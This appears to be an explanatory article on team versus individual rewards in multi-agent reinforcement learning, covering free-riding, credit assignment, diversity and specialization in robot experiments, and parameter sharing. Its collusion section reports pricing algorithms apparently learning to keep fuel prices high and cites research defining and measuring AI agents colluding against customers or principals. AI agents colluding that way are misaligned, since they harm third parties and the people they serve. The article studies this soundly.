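# Team Rewards and Individual Rewards: Their Effects on Diversity, Free-Riding and Collusion among Learning Agents

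## What is the difference between rewarding a team and rewarding each agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network with many adjustable weights. After each batch of trials, a training algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely and the others less likely. Nobody shows the agent a correct answer, so its behavior depends heavily on what the designer chose to reward.

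In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at once. This makes it harder for each agent to learn from its trials, because the result of an action depends on what the other agents do, and their behavior changes as they learn. The designer must also decide whose results determine each agent's reward.

Under an individual reward, each robot in a warehouse scores a point for every parcel it delivers itself, whereas under a team reward, every robot receives the same number, such as the total parcels delivered by all of them. Some tasks have only a team result (a football side wins or loses as a whole), so anyone who prefers individual rewards has to invent them, which is risky. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) point out in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that only a small class of invented rewards comes with a guarantee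 that the best policy for the invented reward is also the best for the real goal.

The designer can also mix the two. If p_i is agent i's own payoff and p̄ is the average payoff of the whole team, agent i included, the mixture is

r_i = (1 − w) × p_i + w × p̄

With w = 0 each agent has a purely individual reward, and with w = 1 all have the same team reward. (Using the team's total instead of its average multiplies the team reward by the number of agents, which leaves the best action unchanged.)

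OpenAI used this formula to train OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2. Its engineers called w "team spirit" and raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. They aimed for 1.0 because they cared about the success of the whole team. They started low, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), because a low value gave each agent a clearer signal about its own fighting skills early on. Even at zero, the rewards would not have been wholly individual, since some events, such as winning the game, rewarded every player on the team.

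### A game for four agents

To see the effect of w, suppose each of four agents can give up 1 unit of reward to create 2 units, which all four share equally. An agent that contributes therefore gives up 1 unit and gets 0.5 back.

| Other agents contributing | Own payoff if it contributes | Own payoff if it does not | Team average if it contributes | Team average if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
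| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the team average by 0.25, whatever the others do. If all four agents maximize their own payoffs, none contributes and each gets 0, whereas each would get 1 if all contributed. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not contributing but all do better if all contribute.

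Under the mixture, contributing changes an agent's reward by (1 − w) × (−0.5) + w × 0.25, which simplifies to −0.5 + 0.75w. This is positive only if w is greater than 2/3. If the designer sets w to one half, each of the four agents still does best by contributing nothing.

Game theorists often measure the share of its own reward that an agent keeps, rather than the weight w on the team average. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how large this share can be, with the rest going to the other agents, while cooperation remains each agent's best choice whatever the others do. In a contribution game where n agents split benefits worth k times what they contribute, the kept share s must be below k/n. Here n is 4 and k is 2, so s must be below 1/2. Under the mixture, an agent keeps 1 − w directly and gets a quarter of w back through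 the average, so s equals 1 − 3w/4. This is below 1/2 when w is above 2/3, the same threshold as before.

Outside such toy games, the threshold has to be found by experiment. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up, a simulated world where agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Agents that started out selfish became fully cooperative once they kept no more than about 25 to 29 percent of their own reward. This corresponds to a w above 0.8 in the mixture.

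### Free-riding by interest and free-riding by ignorance

Free-riding means benefiting from the group's result while contributing little to it. In the four-agent game, an agent free-rides when w is below 2/3 because its reward favors withholding. More training, better exploration or a larger network will only make it withhold more reliably. Resolving this conflict of interest requires changing the reward.

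When w is 1, contributing always raises an agent's reward by 0.25, but the agent may still fail to learn this. If the other three agents are still exploring and each contributes on a random half of the trials, their choices make the shared reward vary with a standard deviation of about 0.22, nearly as much as the agent's own effect. The agent then needs roughly six trials of each action before the difference reaches two standard errors, a common rule of thumb for distinguishing an effect from noise. With a hundred agents and the same cost and benefit, the agent's own effect on the average reward is 0.01 and the standard deviation from the others' choices is about 0.05, so it needs about two hundred trials of each action.

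With individual rewards in the same crowd of a hundred, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.98, against noise of about 0.1, so the agent will learn almost at once that it does better by withholding. This signal is clearer than the team reward's faint one, but unlike the team reward, it gives the agent the wrong incentive.

The difficulty of working out how much each agent, or each action, contributed to a joint result is called the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) traces it to some agents receiving a common reward without having contributed anything substantial. The problem is usually harder in real tasks than in the arithmetic above, because each agent sees only part of what is happening. Sunehag and colleagues describe agents receiving "spurious" rewards, produced by teammates' behavior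 that they could not observe. They call an agent that has learned to do little while a teammate earns the team reward a "lazy agent". One family of remedies replaces the shared reward with a difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result it would have had without that agent.

People often confuse conflicts of interest with credit assignment problems, because in both cases one agent works while another stays idle. The difference is how the idle agent's reward would change if it alone began to contribute. If its reward would fall, it has a conflict of interest, and if its reward would rise, it has a credit assignment problem. Raising w, the weight on the team reward, further is likely to make a credit assignment problem worse.

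Both problems seem to appear in results from Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), whose *SocialJax* is a collection of simulated social dilemmas that includes a version of Clean Up. They varied the ratio of the weight on each teammate's payoff to the weight on the agent's own. (This ratio differs from w; in the four-agent game, w = 2/3 corresponds to a ratio of 1/3.) In Clean Up, the group's return was 0 with individual rewards, 1,780 at a ratio of one half, and 970 with a fully common reward. A conflict of interest would explain the return of 0. It cannot explain the fall from 1,780 to 970, because a common reward leaves no conflict. Guo and colleagues regard the fall as consistent with a credit assignment problem, though they did not test that explanation separately. The common reward did better in Gift Refinement, a game in which tokens grow in value when agents give them away, with a return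 of 505 compared with 299 at a ratio of one half.

A team can do poorly without any free-riding. Agents with identical goals can each choose a sensible action that conflicts with what the others are doing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a test with two copies of an older language model, GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones. Both were supposed to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. One pulled right and the other left, and they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

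Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the success scores +0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets that attempt's score. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that a pivotal choice of tool therefore gets the same credit as trivial formatting. The group here is a set of attempts, not a team of agents. But if several agents produce an attempt together and only the joint outcome is rewarded, everything they wrote gets the same score, including the output of an agent that did nothing useful.

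### Copies of one network

Reward is only one of the things that can make agents alike or different. In much multi-agent work, the agents are copies of a single network, a practice called parameter sharing. Each copy receives its own observations and often, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes, an index number, so that the network can respond differently for agent 1 and agent 2. OpenAI Five, for example, was five replicas with identical weights. Language-model agents also share parameters when a team runs one model under several prompts.

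Researchers share parameters among agents because it can improve learning. Every agent's experience trains the same network, which *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits with making learning nearly N times faster for N agents. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that on one difficult battle map in the video game StarCraft, a team with shared parameters won 91 percent of its games, while a team with separate networks won 13 percent. The gap nearly vanished on easy maps. However, without an index or a role to tell them apart, two copies of the network given the same observation have the same policy, whatever the reward.

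Behavioral diversity is the degree to which agents act differently in the same situation. Two copies of one policy may act differently at a given moment because one is near the river and the other near the apples. This difference doesn't count as behavioral diversity, because they would swap actions if they swapped positions.

Whether diversity helps depends on the task. In the four-agent game, the best outcome has everyone contributing, so identical agents can achieve it. If the rules changed so that a single payment created the whole benefit of 2 and further payments added nothing, the best team would have one payer and three agents that hold back, for a total gain of 1. Four agents that must all follow the same rule and can't see one another's choices would do best if each paid at random about one time in five, for an average total gain of 0.38.

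Homogenization means that agents' behavior or judgments become more alike. Shared weights are an obvious cause. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) names two others that also affect agents with separate networks: training on the same distribution of experience and having the same motivations. The reward scheme matters too. In robot soccer experiments of the 1990s, teams with a shared reward divided into distinct roles, while individually rewarded players came to behave alike. An experiment that changes the reward and the network together cannot show which of them made agents more or less alike.

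### Coordination and collusion

The mixture formula does not include the payoffs of anyone outside the team. Suppose that in the four-agent example, the benefit of 2 from each contribution is taken from the agents' customers. The table and the 2/3 threshold stay the same. If all four agents contribute, they gain 4 in total and the customers lose 8. A designer who raised w to get the agents to cooperate would have succeeded, but the customers would be worse off. If the average had included the customers' payoff, each contribution would have lowered it, and contributing would not have raised an agent's reward even at w = 1.

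Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents taking part at the expense of third parties or of their own principals, the people or organizations they are meant to act for. The agents may be doing just what they do when they coordinate usefully, so we can only tell the two apart by asking whose interests the reward leaves out. Older definitions from economics and law tend to also require secrecy, and often a broken rule. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines collusion more broadly. Under its definition, agents can collude without anything recognizable as intent, and even without any rivalry to overcome, as long as they share a goal that people would not want them to pursue.

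*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion in a way that experiments can measure. A coalition of two or more agents colludes when it coordinates to steer the outcome away from the joint objective that the system's designer intended. The size of the collusion is the score the system reaches in normal operation minus the score it reaches with the coalition at work. This definition suits cases where the principal's interests are written into the objective and some of the agents depart from it. It would miss the case of the four agents and their customers, because there the intended objective is itself the problem and the agents meet it in full.

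Rewarding each agent individually does not prevent collusion. Petrol stations in Germany began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins then rose by 28 percent in markets with two competing stations, and by 9 percent across all markets with competition, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together. The competing stations had no team reward. Each pursued its own profit, and none of their rewards took into account the higher prices that drivers paid.

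## Do agents specialise more under a team reward?

In two robot experiments from the late 1990s, agents with a team reward became more different from one another than agents with individual rewards, but the differences did not always help. Team-rewarded soccer robots divided into roles and won their games. In a foraging task, the team-rewarded robots were the most diverse but collected the least.

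### Robot soccer

Balch (1997), in *Learning Roles*, trained teams of four simulated robots to play soccer. Each robot had three skills: move to the ball, get behind the ball (between the ball and its own goal), or go to the back of the field. It chose a skill based only on whether it was already behind the ball. A policy assigns one skill to each of these two situations, so there are nine possible policies per robot and 6,561 possible teams.

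The opponents had the same skills but did not learn. Balch programmed three of them as forwards and one as a goalie. Any player in front of the ball first got behind it. Once behind it, the forwards moved to the ball and the goalie went to the back of the field.

The learning robots used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every situation and corrects the estimates as rewards come in. Each robot learned separately, and all the estimates started at zero, so the robots began alike but could become different as they learned.

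Under the team reward, all four robots received +1 when their side scored and −1 when the opponents scored. Under the individual reward, only the robot closest to the ball at that moment received the +1 or −1. One robot is always the closest, so the four individual rewards add up to the team reward. The two schemes are the w = 0 and w = 1 cases of the mixture formula, apart from a constant factor.

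Balch ran ten trials with each reward. In each trial the team played 100 games, each ending after a combined ten goals, and the robots kept what they had learned from one game to the next. The team-rewarded sides won about 6 to 4 on average, including the early games, when they had learned little, while the individually rewarded sides lost about 4 to 6.

All ten individually rewarded teams ended up with four identical forwards. All ten team-rewarded teams ended up with one forward, one or two goalies, and one or two "mid-backs", Balch's name for robots that tried to get behind the ball whatever the situation. Only 24 of the 6,561 possible teams have this make-up, so it is implausible that all ten reached it by chance.

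Balch explains the four forwards by arguing that the individual reward gave a robot no reason to defend. A goalie will often be the closest robot to the ball when the other side scores, and almost never when its own side does. It is therefore often penalised, and it earns nothing for its saves. This is a fault of the individual reward Balch chose. A difference reward would also have been specific to each robot, but it would have credited the goalie for its saves. The experiment did not test one, so it compares the team reward with only one, rather crude, way of dividing it among the robots.

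The team-rewarded robots took longer to settle. After 100 games they still averaged 0.25 policy changes per game, against 0.05 for the individually rewarded robots, which stopped changing policies in one longer run of 1,000 games. Where a team-rewarded side had not settled, a single robot was switching between goalie and mid-back, two policies that differ in only one of the two situations. In a team that already has one of each, the fourth robot's choice between them may hardly affect the score, which would leave it with little to learn from.

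### Measuring diversity

To put a number on these differences, Balch borrowed the entropy formula that Claude Shannon had developed for information theory. Sort the agents into groups that share a policy, and let p be the proportion of the team in each group. The team's social entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the groups. Take a team with one forward, two mid-backs and one goalie. The proportions are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and their base-2 logarithms are −2, −1 and −2, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. A team with two goalies and one mid-back gets the same 1.5. Four identical robots score 0, and four robots that all differ score 2, the maximum for a team of that size. By the same formula, the hand-programmed opponents, with three forwards and a goalie, score 0.81. They beat the teams that scored 0 and lost to the teams that scored 1.5.

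Social entropy does not measure how different the groups are. Two robots that disagree in one rare situation count as no more alike than two that never agree. When there are thousands of possible policies, nearly every robot forms its own group and every team gets the maximum score. *Hierarchic Social Entropy* (Balch, 2000) fixes this by first measuring the distance between each pair of robots. This distance is the share of situations in which they choose different actions, weighted by how often they meet each situation. Robots then belong to the same group if their distance is at most some threshold, and the new measure adds up social entropy over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

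Suppose two of three robots differ from each other in 10 percent of the situations they meet, and the third differs from both in 50 percent. For thresholds below 0.1 there are three groups (H = 1.58), between 0.1 and 0.5 there are two (H = 0.92), and above 0.5 there is one (H = 0). The total is 0.1 × 1.58 + 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.53. If the third robot differed from the others in only 20 percent of situations, the total would fall to 0.25. The simple measure would give 1.58 in both cases, because it would put each robot in its own group.

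### Foraging

Balch (1999), in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, applied the refined measure to a foraging task. One to eight simulated robots had ten minutes to search a field ten meters square for 20 red and 20 blue objects and carry each to the bin of its color. The robots had more to learn than in soccer because they chose among six skills, such as wandering, approaching the nearest red object and delivering to the blue bin, based on nine yes-or-no facts about their surroundings.

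Balch compared three rewards. Under the individual reward, a robot earned credit for its own deliveries. Under the team reward, every robot earned credit whenever any of them made a delivery. The shaped reward was an individual reward that also gave credit for intermediate steps, in this case picking up an object and carrying it toward the bin.

At every team size from two upward, the team-rewarded robots were the most diverse. The robots with the shaped reward were the least diverse at all but one team size, and those with the plain individual reward usually fell in between. These diversity results agree with those from soccer, but here the team-rewarded robots also collected the fewest objects. Both kinds of individual reward did about equally well, and matched Balch's best hand-programmed foraging team, in which all the robots followed the same policy. When Balch ranked the learning teams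 by diversity and by performance, the rankings were almost exactly opposite, with a correlation of −0.96.

Balch also tested physical robots using policies learned with the individual reward. Two robots collected 14.6 objects on average after training, compared with 0.4 before. Balch did not test the team reward on physical robots, so the comparison between rewards relies on simulation.

### Useful roles or leftover differences?

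The team-rewarded foragers may have divided the work among themselves, with some specializing in red objects, for example, or they may just have kept differences they started with. The soccer robots started with all their estimates at zero, but Balch gave the foragers random initial estimates. Each foraging team was therefore as diverse as possible before the first trial, and training could only preserve or reduce that diversity.

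An individual reward should quickly reduce any diversity present at the start. If two robots do the same thing in the same situation, they tend to get the same reward, so learning pushes both toward the same policy. Balch gives this as the reason that individually rewarded robots ended up more similar. The shaped reward gives even more specific feedback, because it scores many of the steps along the way. Under the team reward, a robot in a team of eight gets most of its credit for deliveries by the other seven, so it has little indication of which of its own habits to drop. The more specific the feedback was, the lower the diversity, as one would expect if the diversity was there from the start.

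The performance figures also suggest that the team reward did not produce a useful division of labor, since the team-rewarded robots were the worst collectors. The thesis *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems* likewise predicts that agents which start out different will not become alike under a team reward "for a long time, if at all", and it classes such rewards as only a weak driver of diversity. It bases this view on existing literature, not on a new measurement.

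Two details complicate this reading. Balch's measure weights situations by how often the robots meet them, so differences in situations that never came up cannot account for the diversity. And with teams of eight, policy changes became rare under all three rewards, which suggests that the team-rewarded robots had settled on different policies, though these may have been mediocre, and were no longer drifting at random when Balch measured them. Starting the foragers from identical tables would show whether the team reward still made them diverge, but Balch reports no such run. Leftover differences seem the better explanation for foraging, but they can't explain the soccer result, where the robots started alike and ten teams arrived at the same set of roles.

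A later set of experiments did start every robot alike. Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa (2003), in *Diversity and Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems*, simulated robots that pull sticks out of the ground. The sticks are too long for one robot, so the first to find a stick pulls it partway and waits for another to finish pulling it out. Each robot learns only how long to wait before giving up. If there are more robots than sticks, a robot is always free to help, so they can all safely wait a long time. If there are at least as many sticks as robots, robots that wait a long time can get stuck, each holding a different stick, and the team does better when some give up early.

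Li and colleagues wanted to separate diversity that helps from diversity that doesn't. They tracked a team's diversity and performance over the course of training, and defined specialization as diversity multiplied by the correlation between the two. If a team performs better as it becomes more diverse, most of its diversity counts as specialization. If performance doesn't vary with diversity, specialization is near zero, and if performance falls as diversity grows, specialization is negative.

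With four sticks, specialization was high for teams of two to four robots and much lower for teams of five or six, as expected from the reasoning about stuck robots. Diversity changed less. In the larger teams, where being different no longer helped much, diversity dropped faster under the team reward, and the individually rewarded robots kept more useless diversity. Li and colleagues had expected this because their individual reward was noisier. It reflected only a robot's own successful pulls, while the team reward was the rate at which the whole team pulled sticks.

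The extra diversity came with the team reward in foraging, while some of it came with the individual reward in stick-pulling. In both tasks, the reward signal seems to have been too noisy to correct pointless differences between agents. Which reward is noisier depends on the task and the size of the team.

The choice of reward had little effect on how many sticks the robots pulled. An earlier study by the same group, *Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* (2002), had also found no difference in performance between the two rewards, though teams free to specialize generally did at least as well as teams of identical robots. Li and colleagues then made the sticks longer, so that several robots had to grip in succession. The individual reward no longer matched the team's goal, because a robot earned it for passing on a stick that might never come out. Robots given the individual reward still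 did slightly better than those given the team reward in almost all the settings tried.

### Which tasks call for specialists?

Balch guessed that a team may be more likely to benefit from diversity when the task requires several agents. Soccer requires a team, whereas a single robot can forage alone, which could explain why diversity accompanied success in soccer and failure in foraging.

Potter, Meeden and Schultz (2001), in *Heterogeneity in the Coevolved Behaviors of Mobile Robots*, tested this guess with simulated robot shepherds that had to drive a robot sheep into a corral. They evolved the shepherds' neural networks over many generations rather than training them with reinforcement learning. Networks scored higher the closer they kept the sheep to the corral, and the highest scorers were kept. All the shepherds in a trial got the same score, so it works like a team reward. In some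 runs all the shepherds used copies of one network, and in others they could have different networks.

In experiments by Potter and colleagues, one shepherd could not corral a sheep that actively tried to escape, but two could. Two shepherds with the same network succeeded in 99.6 percent of trials and two with different networks in 99.2 percent, a difference well within chance. The researchers then added a fox that tried to reach the sheep and a third shepherd that started out between the two. With these additions, shepherds with different networks succeeded in 87.4 percent of trials, against 75.8 percent for those with the same network. The third shepherd learned to stay between the fox and the sheep while the others herded. The advantage did not come from extra capacity, because a single larger network with about as many adjustable weights as the separate networks combined did worse than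 the small single network.

Needing several robots was therefore not enough to make specialists worthwhile. Potter and colleagues concluded that the benefit of specialising depends on how many distinct skills a task requires. This usefully corrects Balch's guess, but it doesn't explain what makes two skills distinct, or why one robot shouldn't do a bit of both.

### The shape of the team reward

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, give a more exact answer. They consider N equally capable agents that share M tasks. Each agent has one unit of effort and may divide it among the tasks. A function T combines the efforts of all the agents on one task into a score for that task, and a function U combines the task scores into the team reward:

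R = U(T₁, T₂, …, T_M)

Both functions are symmetric, so the reward doesn't depend on which agent does the work or on the order of the tasks, and extra effort never lowers it. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward the team can reach when agents can divide their effort differently, minus the best it can reach when they must all divide it the same way. The gain can't be negative, because agents that are free to differ can still all divide their effort the same way.

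Whether the gain is positive depends on how T and U respond to inequality. T is Schur-convex if the score never falls when a fixed total effort on a task is concentrated in fewer agents, and Schur-concave if the score never rises. "Strictly" means that the score always rises or always falls. The maximum is Schur-convex because it is highest when one agent does everything, and the minimum is Schur-concave because it is highest when all agents do the same amount. The sum and the mean are both Schur-convex and Schur-concave because they depend only on the total.

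Amir and colleagues prove three general theorems, all for at least two agents and two tasks.

The first result concerns tasks that favor concentrated effort. If T is strictly Schur-convex and U rises whenever any task score rises, the gain is positive unless the best team of identical agents has everybody working full-time on the same task. The proof starts from the best identical team and redistributes its effort, keeping the total on each task the same but having agents work full-time on one task as far as possible. Each task for which this makes the efforts unequal gets a higher score, so the team reward rises. If everybody already works full-time on the same task, there is no effort left to concentrate.

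Suppose a task's score is the sum of the squared efforts of the agents working on it. One full-time agent produces a score of 1, while two half-time agents produce only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the team reward is the sum of two such scores, two agents get 2 by taking a task each, but they also get 2 by both working full-time on the first task, so taking different tasks gains them nothing. Now suppose the reward is the sum of the square roots of the scores, so that adding to a score counts for less when it is already high. Taking a task each still gives 2, but identical agents get only 1.41 however they divide their time, so taking different tasks gains 0.59.

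The second theorem covers tasks that favor evenly spread effort. If T is Schur-concave, the gain is zero for any U. In any team, replacing each agent's effort on each task with the team's average effort on that task makes all the agents identical without changing the totals or lowering any task score.

The third is about U. It assumes that task scores are non-negative, that a task nobody works on scores zero, and that the scores add up to the same total however the agents divide their effort. If U is also strictly Schur-convex, meaning that it rises as the scores become more unequal, the gain is again zero, because the team does best by putting all its effort into one task, and identical agents can do that.

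### Two agents and two tasks

The simplest case has two agents and two tasks, with T as the maximum and U as the minimum. A task's score is the highest effort either agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If each agent takes a different task, both scores are 1 and the reward is 1. If the agents must be identical and each gives a share c of its effort to the first task, the scores are c and 1 − c, so the reward is at most 0.5. Letting the agents differ therefore raises the best possible reward by 0.5.

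Suppose instead that T and U are both the mean. The two agents have two units of effort between them, so the two task scores add up to 1 and the reward is 0.5 however they divide it, which leaves no gain. Both cases use a pure team reward, but only the previous one gives the agents a reason to specialize.

| Task score (T) | Team reward (U) | Best with identical agents | Best if agents may differ | Gain | Gain if each agent must pick one task |
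|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | Lowest score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Highest effort | Mean score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean effort | Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean effort | Mean score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest effort | Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest effort | Highest score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters for tasks that agents can't do by halves. In the third row, identical agents that can divide their time give half to each task and lose nothing. If they have to choose, both end up on the same task, the other scores zero, and so does the team. (The first theorem does not strictly apply where U is the minimum, because raising the better of two scores leaves the minimum unchanged. Amir and colleagues worked out the cases with minimum, mean and maximum one by one.)

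"Identical" here means that the agents do exactly the same thing, so it excludes agents that each toss a coin to choose a task, even if they follow the same rule. Two such agents would cover both tasks half of the time. In the first row, where agents must pick one task, they would earn 0.5 on average, and the gain would be 0.5 instead of 1.

### Testing the theory with learning agents

Amir and colleagues then trained agents in four settings to see whether the predicted gains would appear. In each setting, they gave the same team reward to two teams, one with a separate network for each agent and one sharing a single network, and measured the gain as the difference in their results.

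In the matrix game, agents only choose how to divide their effort. In goal capture, they move through a simulated space, and their effort on a goal depends on how close they are to it. In tag, two chasers pursue two escapees among obstacles, and a chaser's effort on an escapee is 1 if it has caught that escapee and 0 otherwise. In the football drill, agents push a ball toward the goal and block a defender. For this drill, the researchers added the U-and-T reward to an ordinary football reward that doesn't have this form, to test whether the prediction still held.

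| T, U | Matrix game (4 agents, 4 tasks, divisible effort) | Goal capture | Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest, lowest | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 1.76 ± 0.72 |
| Highest, mean | 0.72 ± 0.00 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | 1.18 ± 0.11 |
| Mean, lowest | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 1.68 ± 0.24 | not tested |
| Mean, mean | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |

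Figures after ± are standard deviations across training runs. The columns use different scales, so only the sign and the order within a column are comparable. In the matrix game, the theory predicts 0.75 for the first two rows and 0 for the others, and the agents came close. "Mean, lowest" should give a gain only where effort is all or nothing. It gave one in tag, and it gave exactly the predicted 0.25 in a version of the matrix game where agents had to pick one task.

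The weakest result is "highest, mean" in tag. The theory predicts a gain, and the average gain was positive, but it varied so much between runs that the result is hard to take as confirmation. The football result is encouraging because the reward only partly fitted the theory, though it comes from a single drill with two learning agents.

In goal capture under the "highest, lowest" reward, Amir and colleagues could see that the gain came from agents splitting up. Agents with separate networks took one goal each. Agents with a shared network both went to the midpoint between the two goals, which is the best identical agents can do but leaves neither goal properly covered.

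The researchers also used a search algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), to find the reward with the largest gain, rather than choosing a reward and measuring its gain. HetGPS trains two teams in parallel, one with separate networks and one with a shared network. It periodically calculates how a small change to the reward would affect the gap between the teams, and adjusts the reward to widen it. This requires a simulator that provides exact gradients, which many realistic simulators don't.

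In goal capture, the search started with both T and U as plain averages. Over 13 runs, it moved T toward the maximum and U toward the minimum, as the theory predicts. It did so even when it started with T close to the minimum and U close to the maximum. With the sign flipped, the same search would look for rewards under which identical agents are good enough.

Amir and colleagues also gave the goal-capture agents a sensor that detects other agents nearby, and gradually increased its range. As the range grew, the advantage of separate networks disappeared. Agents running the same network could now see each other and head for different goals. A reward may therefore require agents to do different things without requiring them to have different policies, provided that they can see enough to sort out who does what.

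### Back to soccer and foraging

Amir and colleagues did not analyze Balch's experiments, so applying their theory here is a matter of interpretation. It fits soccer quite well if attack and defense are treated as the two tasks. Once one robot is on the ball, a second attacker probably adds little, so T is close to the maximum. A team that neglects either attack or defense will do worse, so U rewards covering both. These are the conditions for a positive gain, and Balch's team-rewarded robots did split into attackers and defenders.

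For foraging, the theory's prediction depends on how the tasks are defined. If the two tasks are collecting red and collecting blue objects, each delivery adds one to the total no matter who makes it, so T and U are both sums and there is nothing to gain from specializing. That agrees with Balch's finding that a team of identical robots did as well as any. But one could also treat each object as a separate task. A second robot heading for the same object then adds nothing, so T is the maximum and the theory predicts a gain from specializing. Amir and colleagues do this second calculation for level-based foraging, a standard test in which agents collect food on a grid. If one agent is enough to pick up an item, identical agents all go to the same square and collect one item per step, while agents that differ can collect several at once.

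Balch's robots could avoid this crowding even if they all followed the same rule. If that rule were "approach the nearest red object", robots in different places would often approach different objects, much as the goal-capture agents split up once they could see each other. The theory is therefore compatible with the foraging result, but someone who didn't already know the result could have used the theory to predict the opposite.

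The heterogeneity gain also can't explain why the diverse foraging teams did worse. It is never negative, because freedom to differ cannot lower the best reward a team could reach. If a team does worse than identical agents, the cause must be how it learned. This also happened in a matrix game with eight agents and eight tasks, where the team was rewarded only if all eight agents picked the same task. The theoretical gain is zero, but agents with separate networks scored 0.75 less than agents with a shared one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They needed more training to learn to pick the same task. Like Balch's foragers, they had a team reward and separate policies, and they stayed different even though this lowered their reward.

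The theory identifies the rewards under which diversity helps a team, but not whether agents will learn to be diverse when it helps and alike when it doesn't. Amir and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Some systems now rely on agents to learn whether to specialise. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every language-model agent in a team on one collective score, without estimating each agent's contribution, and has the agents learn their roles and hierarchy instead of fixing these in advance.

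Learners may not find specialised roles in time, even in soccer, where roles seem natural. Potter and colleagues describe how Sean Luke evolved two kinds of software team for the 1997 RoboCup tournament, one with identical players and one whose players could differ. The second kind had many more possibilities to search and improved much more slowly. Luke thought it might eventually do better, but the identical players were still better when the tournament came, and he entered those.

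## How much sameness comes from shared weights rather than from rewards?

Balch's four soccer robots learned separately, but the individual reward still turned them all into forwards. Agents that share a network may act alike whatever the reward. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, varied the two causes separately in simulated robots whose controllers evolved over many generations.

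### Identical and differing robots

Teams of ten robots had three minutes to carry tokens to one side of a small arena. A neural network controlled each robot, and a string of bits, the robot's genome, set the network's weights. In some teams all ten robots had the same genome, much as agents with parameter sharing have the same weights. In other teams each robot had its own genome.

Under individual selection, a robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its own score, whichever team it was in. Under team selection, the chance depended on the team's total score. These therefore work much like individual and team rewards. Waibel and colleagues tried all four combinations on three tasks, with 20 runs of each. Each run lasted 300 generations of 100 teams each.

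One robot could carry a small token, but a large token needed at least two.

| Task | Tokens | Who scored for a delivery | Which teams did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual foraging | 6 small | The carrier, 1 point | Differing robots, individual selection |
| Cooperative foraging | 4 large | All ten robots, 1 point each | Identical robots, either selection |
| Altruistic foraging | 6 small, 4 large | The carrier for a small token, all ten robots for a large one | Identical robots, either selection |

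With identical robots, the level of selection made no significant difference to performance in any task. This is almost mathematically guaranteed, because the score of a team of clones is the sum of the scores that a single genome earned, so selecting individuals and selecting teams favor the same genomes. Waibel and colleagues also tried a rule under which only the best 30 percent reproduced. The two levels of selection could then have produced different results, but again there was no significant difference.

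When the robots in a team differed, the level of selection changed their behavior. In the altruistic task, robots under individual selection collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Under team selection, they collected a higher proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. A small token put its carrier ahead of its teammates, whereas a large token gave everyone the same point. Total scores did not differ significantly, so performance alone would not have revealed the change.

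In the cooperative task, the best teams of identical robots scored up to 70 percent more than the best teams of differing robots. One of two possible reasons Waibel and colleagues tested was that ten differing robots try out ten genomes at once, but test each one less thoroughly. Removing this difference eliminated the advantage that differing robots had in individual foraging, but not their disadvantage in the other two tasks.

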